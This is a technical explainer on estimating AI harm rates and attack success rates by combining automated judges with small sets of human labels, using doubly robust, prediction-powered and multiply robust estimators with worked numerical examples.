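# Multiply robust estimation of AI harm rates from several automated judges and a small set of human labels

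## What is a harm rate, and why estimate it from both judges and human labels?

The harm rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs in a stated population that human raters would label harmful. Developers consult harm rates before releasing a model, and researchers use them to compare models, attacks and defences. In red teaming, where testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs, the usual version is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

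People cannot read every output of a system that produces millions, so evaluators leave most of the reading to judges, which are language models or classifiers that automatically score outputs for harm. Judges cost little to run but are sometimes wrong. People therefore also label a small part of the same outputs, called the labelled sample, which is more accurate than the judges' scores. Statisticians faced the same problem in surveys and clinical studies long before anyone used a language model as a judge.

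### What the rate depends on

A harm rate depends first on the population of conversations it covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model responded to harmful requests without furthering the harm. It did so 94.67% of the time through the programming interface, with no standing instructions from a product, and 99.53% of the time on the consumer site claude.ai, which adds such instructions. The corresponding harm rates are 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference for the same model. Every prompt in the test was a harmful request, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary conversations. The main test set in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is even further from everyday use. OpenAI built it around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

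The definition of harm matters as much. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm while 23 gave none. They distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether the output could cause harm, two questions that evaluators tend to merge. One model in their tests answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two classifiers flagged as violent and two other judges treated as parody. The cutoff on a scale can also change the result. Using one judge's scores from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues found a harm rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

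Human labels also depend on who the raters are. Someone who programs can tell whether malicious code would run, as Wan and colleagues point out, but may accept a fabricated claim about a country they know little about. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses with a Cohen's kappa of 0.692, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some responses don't fit a yes-or-no label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses, and after they reconciled their differences, only 132 were clearly safe or clearly harmful. That sample deliberately over-represents responses on which automated judges disagreed, so ambiguity is probably rarer elsewhere.

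A harm rate is therefore specific to a set of outputs, a definition of harm, and a group of raters. Statistical methods cannot fix a bad labelling guideline, because they are meant to estimate the rate these raters would have found if they had read every output.

### Notation and a few statistical terms

The same symbols serve throughout.

- Y is the human label: 1 if the rater calls the output harmful, 0 if not.
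- X is what is known about an output before anyone labels it, such as its topic, its language and the product it came from. The judges score outputs before people do, so X can include their scores.
- J1 to JK are the scores of the K judges, available for every output.
- R is 1 if the output received a human label and 0 if it did not.
- π(X) is the probability that an output with characteristics X receives a label.
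- m(X) is the expected label given X. For a yes-or-no label, this is the probability that a rater would call such an output harmful.
- θ is the harm rate, the average of Y over the whole population.

The difficulty is that θ averages Y over all outputs, while the evaluator sees Y only where R is 1.

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at θ. Its bias is the gap between θ and the average guess over many imagined repetitions of the study. Its variance measures how much the guesses scatter across those repetitions. An estimator is consistent if it gets arbitrarily close to θ as the data grow. More data normally shrink the variance but may not reduce the bias. For example, a flawed judge's average score over ten million outputs has very low variance but is still biased.

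A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that would capture θ in 95% of repetitions. Coverage is how often the intervals actually capture θ, and a simulation can measure it because the true θ is known. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations that pair about 2,000 artificial outputs with 20, 100 or 200 human labels on average. They repeat each setting 1,000 times and record the bias, the coverage of 90% intervals and their average width. The lowest true rate in these simulations is 10%, well above many harm rates, and rare harms are harder to estimate.

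As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, an interval computed on a benchmark describes a wider population only if the benchmark's items represent that population. For example, if a set contains only hard prompts, even a narrow interval computed on it describes the failure rate for hard prompts, not for prompts in general.

### Why high agreement does not make the average right

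Researchers usually validate a judge by counting how often it agrees with people. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a defence of the same name that makes models with audio input refuse harmful spoken requests, and used a language model to judge whether responses were unsafe. To check the judge's agreement with people, they had annotators label 500 of the responses without knowing which model had produced them, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

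| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Humans: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

The judge and the humans agree on 454 of 500 responses (90.8%), with a kappa of 0.811. Yet the judge calls 226 responses (45.2%) unsafe, while the humans call 186 (37.2%) unsafe, a difference of eight percentage points.

Disagreement is the share of false flags *plus* the share of misses (here 8.6% + 0.6% = 9.2%), while the error in the judge's average is the share of false flags *minus* the share of misses (8.6% − 0.6% = 8.0 points). Agreement of 90.8% therefore guarantees only that the judge's average lies within 9.2 points of the human one, in either direction, which is almost useless when the harm rate is near 5%.

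The errors were also systematic. In all 43 false flags, the model began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the harm. The judge reacted to the topic, so a larger sample would have contained more such responses and had the same bias.

Lin and colleagues used a stratified sample of responses from five models, with and without the defence, and added two kinds of attack on one of the models. The 37.2% is therefore not the harm rate of any system in use, and the eight-point gap would not carry over to another mix. Suppose the judge had the same error rates, flagging 43 of every 314 safe responses and missing 3 of every 186 harmful ones, in a population where 5% of responses are harmful. The harm rate estimated from its labels would then be about 18%, even though those labels would still match human labels 87% of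 the time.

Agreement can even rank judges in the wrong order. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on 1,040 identical outputs from two models, of which their annotator labelled 48 harmful. Their counts of misses and false flags for four of the evaluators give these figures:

| Evaluator | Harms missed | False flags | Agreement with the human | Implied harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
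| Human label | – | – | – | 4.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 96.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation makes by far the most errors, missing 35 of the 48 harms, yet it comes closest to the human rate because its misses and false flags happen to largely cancel. A judge that passed every output as safe would agree with the human 95.4% of the time and report a harm rate of zero. OpenAI Moderation's errors no longer cancel when the population changes. When the two models are considered separately, it estimates harm rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% from the human labels, so it makes the second model look about twice as dangerous as the first. The HarmBench classifier ranks them in the opposite order, at 4.4% and 1.9%. All the human labels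 come from one annotator, so they are a reference point rather than the truth, but the judges' instability does not depend on that.

A judge's bias can vary in direction as well as size. Lin and colleagues conclude that their judge's rates are upper bounds, which is reasonable for that judge on those responses. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* instead underestimated the harm rate by about six points. It matched the experts on 234 of 270 responses, missed 26 subtle harms and raised about ten false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which draws on 6,442 human-verified samples, finds that standard judges substantially overstate the success of attacks, partly because attacks can produce distorted text unlike the harmful responses that judges learned to recognise. Judges' errors also depend on subject matter. Those in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety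 Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) did worse on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harms such as violence. An evaluator therefore has to estimate a judge's bias from human labels on the outputs in question, rather than subtract a figure taken from an earlier paper.

### What labels alone would cost

If human labels are the standard, an evaluator could ignore the judges, label a random sample and report the share of harmful outputs. This estimate is unbiased, but its variance is high when there are few labels. With n random labels and a harm rate θ, the 95% interval is about ±1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n). For 500 labels and a rate of 5%, that is ±1.9 points, or roughly 3% to 7%. An interval this wide does little to show whether a new model's harm rate is 4% or 6%.

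The interval narrows with the square root of the number of labels, so halving its width takes four times as many. Estimating a 5% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 labels. Rarer harms are harder to estimate. At the 0.47% rate implied by Anthropic's figure for claude.ai, a random sample of 500 labeled outputs would contain two or three harmful ones on average, and about one such sample in eleven would contain none.

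Automated grading is much cheaper than human grading. In a study of open-ended answers, though not of harm specifically, the American research organisation RAND found that its best automated grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-expert humans and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. Judges can score every output, and to the extent that their scores predict the label, they add information that a few hundred labels alone cannot provide.

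### Which outputs receive labels

The calculation for 500 labels assumed that the outputs to label were chosen at random. Evaluators often choose outputs in other ways, and these then represent the rest only if two conditions hold.

Selection is ignorable if, among outputs with the same X, whether an output is labelled is unrelated to what its label would be. Suppose an evaluator sends raters a random half of all medical answers and a random tenth of everything else. Medical answers make up 20% of the population and 10% of them are harmful; of the others, 2% are. The true harm rate is 3.6%, but 6.4% of the labelled outputs are harmful because medical answers are overrepresented in the sample. The evaluator can correct this by computing the rate for each topic and weighting it by the topic's share of the population, since topic is part of X and labelling was random within each topic. But if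 staff also forwarded answers they found alarming and kept no record of why, labelled medical answers would be harmful more often than unlabelled ones, and the evaluator could not use X to work out how much more often.

Positivity requires every kind of output to have some chance of being labelled, so π(X) must be above zero for every X that occurs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a review that does not meet this condition. Automated evaluations graded the model's responses for content safety, then staff reviewed the flagged content and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous material, which was the review's purpose, and the card reports changes from the previous model rather than harm rates. But the review would not be a sound basis for a harm rate, because a harmful response that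 the grader passed had no chance of reaching a reviewer. The review could therefore only lower the count of harms. Applied to the 500 SARSteer responses, the same procedure would remove the 43 false flags but leave the three missed harms undetected. Labels that a judge has helped to choose need separate treatment.

Where both conditions hold, evaluators can use the labels to correct a judge's average. Some of the estimators that do this are doubly robust, meaning that they stay consistent if either a model of the label or a model of the selection is right. Most evaluators, though, have several judges and no good way of knowing which to trust. A common solution is to take a majority vote. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) does this with seven safety judges, whose agreement on the full dataset is low (Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters, is 0.232). Voting helps when the judges err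 on different outputs. But if four of the seven flag a refusal because it mentions a dangerous topic, the majority is wrong too, and the vote count doesn't reveal the error. Many harmful outputs are also ones that judges disagree on. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the eight evaluators split on only 112 of 1,040 outputs, but those 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human called harmful. Can several imperfect judges and a small set of human labels together protect the estimate when any one judge fails?

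## How does a doubly robust estimator correct one judge with human labels?

With a single judge, the method combines two older estimators, one that predicts the missing human labels and one that reweights the labels people gave. Each is consistent only if its own model is correct.

### Predicting labels or weighting them

To predict the missing labels, the evaluator fits an outcome model to the labelled sample, written m̂(X), where the hat marks an estimate. The evaluator then predicts the label of all N outputs and averages the predictions:

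θ̂ = (1/N) Σ m̂(Xᵢ)

Reporting a judge's average score is the crudest version of this, with the score J in place of m̂(X). The estimate is consistent if m̂ is right, but any average error in m̂ carries over to the estimate. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, warn that this error can be serious when labelled and unlabelled outputs look very different, because m̂ then has to extrapolate to the unlabelled ones.

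Weighting involves no predictions. In the earlier example, an evaluator labelled half of all medical answers and a tenth of everything else, so each labelled medical answer stands for two outputs and each of the other labelled answers stands for ten. Inverse probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson proposed for surveys in 1952, multiplies each label by 1/π̂(X):

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ)) Yᵢ

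Unlabelled outputs have R = 0, so they add nothing. This works when π̂ is right. Among outputs with the same X, a share π(X) have labels, and if selection is ignorable, those labels average m(X). The average of RY/π over these outputs is therefore π(X) × m(X)/π(X) = m(X), and the average of m(X) over the population is θ.

Weighting fails if the selection model is wrong. If π̂ is 1% for some kind of output and the true probability is 2%, every labelled harm of that kind counts twice as much as it should. Kang and Schafer point out that even a mild lack of fit produces large errors in the weights where π is close to zero. Even when the model is right, a labelled harmful output that had a 1% chance of being labelled counts as a hundred, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that output happened to be in the sample. Weighting also does not use the judge's scores for unlabelled outputs, which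 are most of its scores.

### The combined estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the average prediction and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors that the human labels reveal:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ m̂(Xᵢ) + (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ)) (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))

The residual is the difference Y − m̂(X). If the model predicts too much harm, the residuals are negative on average and lower the estimate. Statisticians call this estimator augmented inverse probability weighting, or AIPW.

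Its bias takes only a few lines to derive. Treat m̂ and π̂ as fixed functions and compare what one output contributes to the estimate with its true label:

m̂ + (R/π̂)(Y − m̂) − Y = (R/π̂ − 1)(Y − m̂)

Now average over outputs with the same X. Among these, R averages π(X) and Y averages m(X). Ignorable selection makes R and Y unrelated within the group, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. Averaging over all values of X then gives the bias:

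bias = E[(π(X)/π̂(X) − 1)(m(X) − m̂(X))]

The bias is zero if either model is right, because a correct selection model makes π/π̂ − 1 zero everywhere and a correct outcome model makes m − m̂ zero everywhere. When both models are wrong, their errors multiply, so weights that are off by 10% and predictions that are off by two percentage points produce a bias of at most 0.2 points. The estimator still requires ignorable selection, which the derivation used, and positivity, without which it has no residuals for some kinds of output.

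The medical example, where the true harm rate is 3.6%, shows the formula at work. Suppose the wrong outcome model predicts 5% for every answer, when the true rates are 10% for medical answers and 2% for the rest, and the wrong selection model gives every answer the overall labelling rate of 18%. The estimates then average:

| | Right selection model | Wrong selection model | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
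| Right outcome model | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Wrong outcome model | 3.6% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Weights only | 3.6% | 6.4% | – |

In the case where only the outcome model is wrong, its predictions average 5%. The harm rate for medical answers is five percentage points higher than predicted, and they are a fifth of the population, so the correction adds 1.0 point. The rate for other answers is three points lower than predicted, so the correction subtracts 2.4 points. The corrected estimate is 5.0 + 1.0 − 2.4 = 3.6%. When only the selection model is wrong, the residuals average zero within each topic, so how the evaluator weights them makes no difference.

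Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, tested this in 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 observations each, with a true mean of 1. Weighting with a wrong selection model had a bias of −0.31, and predicting with a wrong outcome model had a bias of −0.36. The combined estimator's bias was −0.02 when only the outcome model was wrong and 0.00 when only the selection model was wrong. Its bias was −0.32 when both were wrong, so it needs at least one correct model. Combining the two methods added little variance. The combined estimator had the same variance as prediction alone (0.04) when the outcome model was correct, and the same variance as weighting alone (0.11) when it was wrong.

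Bang and Robins also suggest checking the models by comparing the three estimates. The selection model is suspect if the combined estimate differs from the weighted one by more than chance would explain, and the outcome model is suspect if the combined estimate differs that much from the average prediction. This check can miss a problem because two estimates may be wrong by the same amount. In the medical example, the combined and weighted estimates are both 6.4% under the wrong selection model.

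When both models are right, the variance of the estimator is

Var(θ̂) = (1/N) { Var(m(X)) + E[Var(Y | X)/π(X)] }

For a yes-or-no label, Var(Y | X) is m(X)(1 − m(X)). The Var(m(X)) term comes from differences between kinds of output, and all N outputs, labelled or not, help to average it out. The Var(Y | X) term is the variation in labels that X cannot predict. Only the labelled outputs carry information about that variation, which is why the formula divides it by π(X). Weighting alone has a further term inside the braces, E[m(X)²(1 − π(X))/π(X)], which the predictions remove. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) notes that with the true m(X) the estimator reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest large-sample variance available without further assumptions about the data. A poor outcome model reduces that precision, and Bang and Robins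 concede that a very bad one can make the combined estimator less precise than weighting alone.

### From survey sampling to missing data

Survey statisticians had the main idea by 1976. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman worked with samples whose selection probabilities the statistician had set, and they had background information on everyone in the population. Their difference estimator adds the average residual in the sample to the average prediction for the population. Rosén (2000), in *Generalized regression estimation and Pareto πps*, explains that it is unbiased for any sampling design and any model coefficients, and that the model's quality affects only the estimator's precision. The coefficients are normally unknown, so later survey statisticians estimated them from the sample, which gave the generalized regression estimator.

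In clinical and epidemiological studies, nobody sets the selection probabilities, because patients drop out or miss a test for their own reasons. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed a class of weighted estimators for missing data in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (1994), where the probability of being observed is either known or modelled. They proved that the best estimator in the class reaches the efficiency bound. Bang and Robins credit Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999) with showing that such an estimator is doubly robust. Kang and Schafer add that the survey statisticians' regression estimators have the same property, and say this was not widely known.

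Bang and Robins extended the method to studies that follow people over time, and gave a version that runs on ordinary regression software. The analyst adds 1/π̂(X) to the outcome model as an extra predictor. Fitting the model makes the weighted residuals sum to zero, so the correction term is zero and the average prediction is doubly robust by itself. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) compares four ways to build a doubly robust estimator of treatment effects, including AIPW.

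Like a survey statistician, an evaluator of AI systems can usually choose π and record it when drawing the labelled sample, because the outputs are already in a database and there is no nonresponse.

### Prediction-powered inference

The simplest choice is to label n of the N outputs at random, which makes π equal to n/N for every output. With this constant in the doubly robust estimator, and the judge's score as the outcome model, the formula becomes

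θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Jᵢ)

where the second sum covers only the labelled outputs. This is prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced to machine learning. Their original version averages the scores of the unlabelled outputs only, which makes little difference when few outputs have labels. They acknowledge that for a mean it is the survey statisticians' difference estimator, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) develops the connection. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) likewise describes PPI as AIPW with a known selection probability. What PPI added was mainly an extension to other quantities, such as quantiles and regression coefficients, with any black-box model supplying the predictions. A harm rate is a mean, so for this purpose the formula is about fifty years old and only the source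 of the predictions is new.

PPI is unbiased however bad the judge is. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proves this by showing that the expected score plus the expected value of label minus score equals the expected label, whatever the score. In the medical example, PPI would give 6.4% on average even with a judge that scores every answer 5%. In the bias formula, π/π̂ − 1 is zero because the evaluator knows π, so the protection comes from the random draw, not the judge. If labelling depended on X and the evaluator still used a constant π̂, a bad judge could bias the estimate. This is why Song and colleagues say that the original PPI is not doubly robust in the usual sense.

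An unbiased estimate can still be a worse one than the labels would give alone. When only a small share of outputs have labels, Song and colleagues show that PPI has a lower variance than the labels alone only if

Var(J) < 2 Cov(Y, J)

A judge that raises many false alarms about a rare harm fails this test. Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful and the judge has the error rates that Lin and colleagues measured for theirs. With 500 labels and a very large number of unlabelled outputs, the standard error (the square root of the variance) would be about 1.0 percentage point for labels alone and 1.5 for PPI, so the evaluator would do better to use only the labels.

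Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by multiplying the judge's scores by a coefficient λ:

θ̂ = (average label) + λ × (average score of unlabelled outputs − average score of labelled outputs)

With λ = 0 this is the average label, and with λ = 1 it is the original PPI. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because in a random sample the two average scores differ only by chance. The evaluator can therefore choose the λ that minimises the variance:

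λ* = Cov(Y, J) / ((1 + r) Var(J))

Here r is the number of labelled outputs divided by the number of unlabelled ones. When r is small, λ* is close to the slope of a straight line fitted to the labels against the scores. A judge unrelated to the human labels has a slope near zero, so its scores barely affect the estimate. In large samples PPI++ is never worse than labels alone, but in small ones the evaluator has to estimate λ from few labels, which adds noise. Song and colleagues cite a result by Mani and colleagues that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats labels alone only if the correlation between score and label exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.04 with 500. Harm labels aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a guide.

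### A worked example

Suppose a judge flags 800 of 10,000 outputs, and people label 500 drawn at random:

| | Humans: harmful | Humans: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flagged | 24 | 21 | 45 |
| Judge: not flagged | 3 | 452 | 455 |
| Total | 27 | 473 | 500 |

The evaluator could estimate the harm rate in four ways:

| Estimator | Calculation | Harm rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
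| Labels alone | 27/500 | 5.4% | 1.0 |
| Judge alone | 800/10,000 | 8.0% | 0.3, but biased |
| Raw judge, corrected (PPI) | 8.0% + (27 − 45)/500 | 4.4% | 1.0 |
| Recalibrated judge, corrected | 8% × 24/45 + 92% × 3/455 | 4.9% | 0.8 |

The raw judge's residuals are −1 for each of the 21 false flags, +1 for each of the three misses and 0 for everything else. They average −3.6 percentage points, which lowers the judge's 8.0% to 4.4%.

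Recalibration refits the judge's scores to the human labels, so that each score estimates the expected label. A yes-or-no judge has only two scores to refit. Of the 45 labeled outputs that the judge flagged, 24 were harmful, so every flagged output gets a score of 0.533. Of the 455 labeled outputs it didn't flag, three were harmful, so every unflagged output gets 0.007. These scores average 4.9% across all 10,000 outputs. The correction term is zero here because the recalibrated scores equal the average label within each group.

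For both corrected estimates, the standard error is approximately

√( Var(residual)/n + Var(score)/N )

With 500 labels and 10,000 outputs, nearly all of the estimator's variance comes from the residuals. The labels have a variance of 0.051. Subtracting the raw judge's scores removes little of that variance, leaving residuals with a variance of 0.047, while the recalibrated judge's scores reduce it to 0.028.

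Recalibration leaves the judge's decisions unchanged and only changes the scores attached to them. With a raw score of 1, each of the 21 false flags among the 45 has a residual of −1, and each correct flag has a residual of 0. With a score of 0.533, each false flag has a residual of −0.53 and each correct flag a residual of +0.47. The squared residuals of the flagged outputs then add up to 11.2 instead of 21. The recalibrated score is partly wrong for every flagged output instead of completely wrong for nearly half of them, and this lowers the variance because errors are squared, which gives large errors much more weight than small ones.

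It also explains why the two corrected estimates differ. By chance, 9% of the labelled sample was flagged, compared with 8% of all outputs, so the sample probably contains slightly too much harm. PPI subtracts the whole extra percentage point from the labelled average, which gives 5.4 − 1.0 = 4.4%. But flagged outputs are only 53 points more likely to be harmful than unflagged ones, so an extra point of flags should add only about 0.53 points of harm. Subtracting 0.53 instead gives about 4.9%.

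This adjustment has the same form as the one in PPI++, with the slope from the labelled sample as the coefficient. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that for yes-or-no judges and labels, optimally tuned PPI++ and the recalibrated estimator are equivalent in large samples, though they can differ slightly in small ones. The formula that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic recommend estimates the variance of the scores from all 10,000 outputs instead of the 500 labelled ones, and gives 4.8% here.

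The gain in precision depends on how far the raw scores are from the expected label. In simulations with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* finds that the recalibrated estimator's intervals are typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. A test on real data used 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of chatbots. People's preferences were the human labels, and 10% of the comparisons were the labelled sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the recalibrated estimator and PPI++ had close to the intended 90% coverage, with intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI. Intervals computed from the judge alone had zero coverage in three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair. The win rates in this test were near 50%, so it supports the ranking of the methods but is only weak evidence of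 how well the intervals work for rare harms.

Judges that give graded scores leave more room for improvement. For example, outputs scored 1 to 4 might almost never be harmful, while those scored 5 usually are. A single coefficient can only rescale the scores, so it cannot capture that jump. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) compares two kinds of recalibration. A straight-line fit is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, has the lowest large-sample variance of any adjustment that keeps the scores in order. It suits a judge that ranks outputs well but whose scores are too high or too low. If harm does not consistently rise with the score, the evaluator can instead estimate the average label at each score, provided each has enough labels.

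A recalibration model will match the labels it was fitted to better than it matches new ones. The residuals on those labels are then too small, and the confidence interval comes out too narrow. This effect is small when only two parameters are fitted to 500 labels, but it can be large when the model has many inputs. Song and colleagues show the effect in housing data, where using the same observations to train the predictor and to correct it brought coverage below the intended level. Cross-fitting avoids the problem by dividing the labelled outputs into, say, five groups and computing each group's residuals with a model fitted only to the other four. Every label is still used for both fitting and correction, but none influences the prediction for its own output.

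## How can an estimator stay correct if any one of several models is right?

A doubly robust estimator uses one outcome model and one selection model, and it stays correct if at least one of them is right. An evaluator with several judges usually has more candidates than that. One outcome model might predict the human label from judge A's scores, another from judge B's, and a third from topic and language. There may also be several plausible selection models for how staff chose which outputs to label. If the evaluator picks one model of each kind, both may be wrong even though a discarded candidate was right.

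Han and Wang (2013), in *Estimation with missing data*, proposed an estimator that uses all the candidate models and is consistent if any one of them is right. Statisticians call this property multiple robustness. Like double robustness, it requires ignorable selection and positivity.

### Matching every candidate's average

The estimate is a weighted average of the human labels,

θ̂ = Σ wᵢYᵢ

where the sum covers the n labelled outputs and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The evaluator finds the weights as follows:

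1. Fit each candidate outcome model to the labelled sample. Fit each candidate selection model to all N outputs, since the evaluator knows for every output whether it has a label.
2. Compute each fitted model's value for every output, and average those values over all N outputs.
3. Choose weights for the labelled outputs so that each model's weighted average over the labelled sample equals its plain average over all N outputs.

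If h₁, h₂ and so on stand for the fitted candidates of both kinds, step 3 requires for each of them that

Σ wᵢhₖ(Xᵢ) = (1/N) Σ hₖ(Xᵢ)

with labelled outputs on the left and all outputs on the right. Survey statisticians call this calibration, and have long used it to make a sample agree with known census totals. It changes how much each output counts, whereas recalibrating a judge changes the judge's scores.

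### An example with two judges

Suppose a system has produced 1,000 outputs. Judge A flags 300 of them and judge B flags 200, including 150 that A also flags. People label 100 outputs, mostly ones on which the judges disagree. Among these 100, they find harm in half of the outputs that A flagged and a tenth of the rest, whether or not B flagged them.

| Flagged by | All outputs | Labels | Harmful labels (expected) |
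|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 150 | 10 | 5 |
| A only | 150 | 40 | 20 |
| B only | 50 | 40 | 4 |
| Neither | 650 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |

The true harm rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 22%. The labelled average is 30%, because A flagged half of the labelled outputs but only 30% of all outputs. The judges' flag rates are also wrong, at 30% for A and 20% for B.

Any weights that match both flag rates give A's flagged outputs 30% of the total weight and B's 20%. Many sets of weights do this, because the total weight t on outputs that both judges flagged can vary. The outputs flagged only by A then carry 0.3 − t, those flagged only by B carry 0.2 − t, and the rest carry 0.5 + t. The expected estimate is 22% for every t, because A's flagged outputs always carry 30% of the weight and half of them are harmful, while the other outputs carry 70% and a tenth of them are harmful.

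The evaluator did not need to know that A was the judge to rely on. Matching B's flag rate as well did not bias the estimate, although B's flags add no information about harm once A's are known.

### How empirical likelihood chooses the weights

Many sets of weights can satisfy the matching conditions. Han and Wang choose among them using empirical likelihood, which treats wᵢ as the probability of drawing labelled output i. The product of all the weights is then the likelihood of the labelled sample, and the method chooses the weights that maximize this product while meeting the conditions. Without the conditions, every output would get the same weight, 1/n. The conditions make the weights unequal, and the product falls sharply if any weight gets close to zero.

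The solution has a simple form. Let gₖ(X) be candidate k's value for an output minus its average over all N outputs. Then

wᵢ = (1/n) × 1 / (1 + ρ₁g₁(Xᵢ) + ρ₂g₂(Xᵢ) + …)

with one number ρₖ for each candidate. These are Lagrange multipliers, and they take whatever values make the matching conditions hold:

Σ gₖ(Xᵢ) / (1 + ρ₁g₁(Xᵢ) + ρ₂g₂(Xᵢ) + …) = 0 for every k

where the sum again covers the labelled outputs.

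In the two-judge example, the product is largest at t = 0.028. Outputs flagged by both judges then carry 2.8% of the weight (their true share of the population is 15%), those flagged only by A carry 27.2% (15%), those flagged only by B carry 17.2% (5%), and those flagged by neither carry 52.8% (65%). The weights therefore understate how often the judges agree, but the expected estimate is still 22%. The estimate from any particular set of 100 labels would differ from 22% by chance, with a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points.

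These equations can be hard to solve, because they may have several solutions and a standard algorithm may not converge. Han reformulated the problem in 2014 as minimising

F(ρ) = −(1/N) Σ Rᵢ log(1 + ρ₁g₁(Xᵢ) + ρ₂g₂(Xᵢ) + …)

over values of ρ that keep the expression inside the logarithm positive for every labelled output. Setting the slope of F to zero gives back the matching conditions. F is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that moves downhill cannot get stuck at a false solution.

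Han (2014), in *Multiply Robust Estimation in Regression Analysis With Missing Data*, solves the problem with a modified Newton–Raphson algorithm and extends the method from averages to regression coefficients. He also notes that the estimator resists the extreme fitted probabilities that make inverse probability weighting unstable. A fitted probability is only one input to a weight that must also satisfy the other conditions. Zhang and Han, in *Multiply Robust Methods for Missing Data Problems*, provide the method as an R package. The user supplies a list of outcome models and a list of selection models, and the package returns the estimate and, if requested, a standard error computed by resampling the data.

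Sometimes no suitable weights exist. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2020) state in *Empirical Likelihood Weighted Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* that the averages to be matched must lie inside the convex hull of the candidates' values in the sample, which means that some positive weighting of the sample can reach them. This is a practical problem when harms are rare. If a judge flags 1% of outputs and people label 50 at random, there is a 60% chance that the labelled sample contains no flagged output, and no weighting can then raise the judge's flag rate in that sample from zero to 1%.

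### Why one right candidate is enough

Suppose first that one of the outcome candidates is right, so that it equals m(X). Split each label into its expected value and a remainder:

θ̂ = Σ wᵢm(Xᵢ) + Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))

The matching condition for this candidate makes the first sum equal to the average of m(X) over all N outputs, which approaches θ. The weights in the second sum depend on X and on which outputs have labels. Ignorable selection means that labels average m(X) among labelled outputs with the same X, so the second sum averages zero and shrinks as the number of labels grows. (The candidates were fitted to the same labels, which makes the weights depend slightly on them, but this effect disappears in large samples.)

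This proof uses neither the other candidates nor empirical likelihood, which is why every set of matching weights worked in the example.

Chan and Yam (2014), in *Oracle, Multiple Robust and Multipurpose Calibration in a Missing Response Problem*, give a version of this proof that covers more than a single right candidate. It is enough that some linear combination of the outcome candidates is right:

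m(X) = a₀ + a₁m̂₁(X) + a₂m̂₂(X) + …

Weights that match each candidate's average also match the average of any such combination, including the constant a₀, because the weights add up to 1. So the evaluator never has to estimate the coefficients. The two-judge example used this result, since the expected label there is 0.1 + 0.4 × (A's flag), where A's raw flag is 0 or 1.

The result also holds when neither judge is right alone but a linear combination of the two is. Suppose 5% of outputs that neither judge flags are harmful, a flag from A adds 30 percentage points, and a flag from B adds 20. The labelled average is again 30%. The true rate is 5% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 18%, and any weights that match both flag rates give 18% in expectation. Different matching weights give different expected answers only when no linear combination of the candidates is right.
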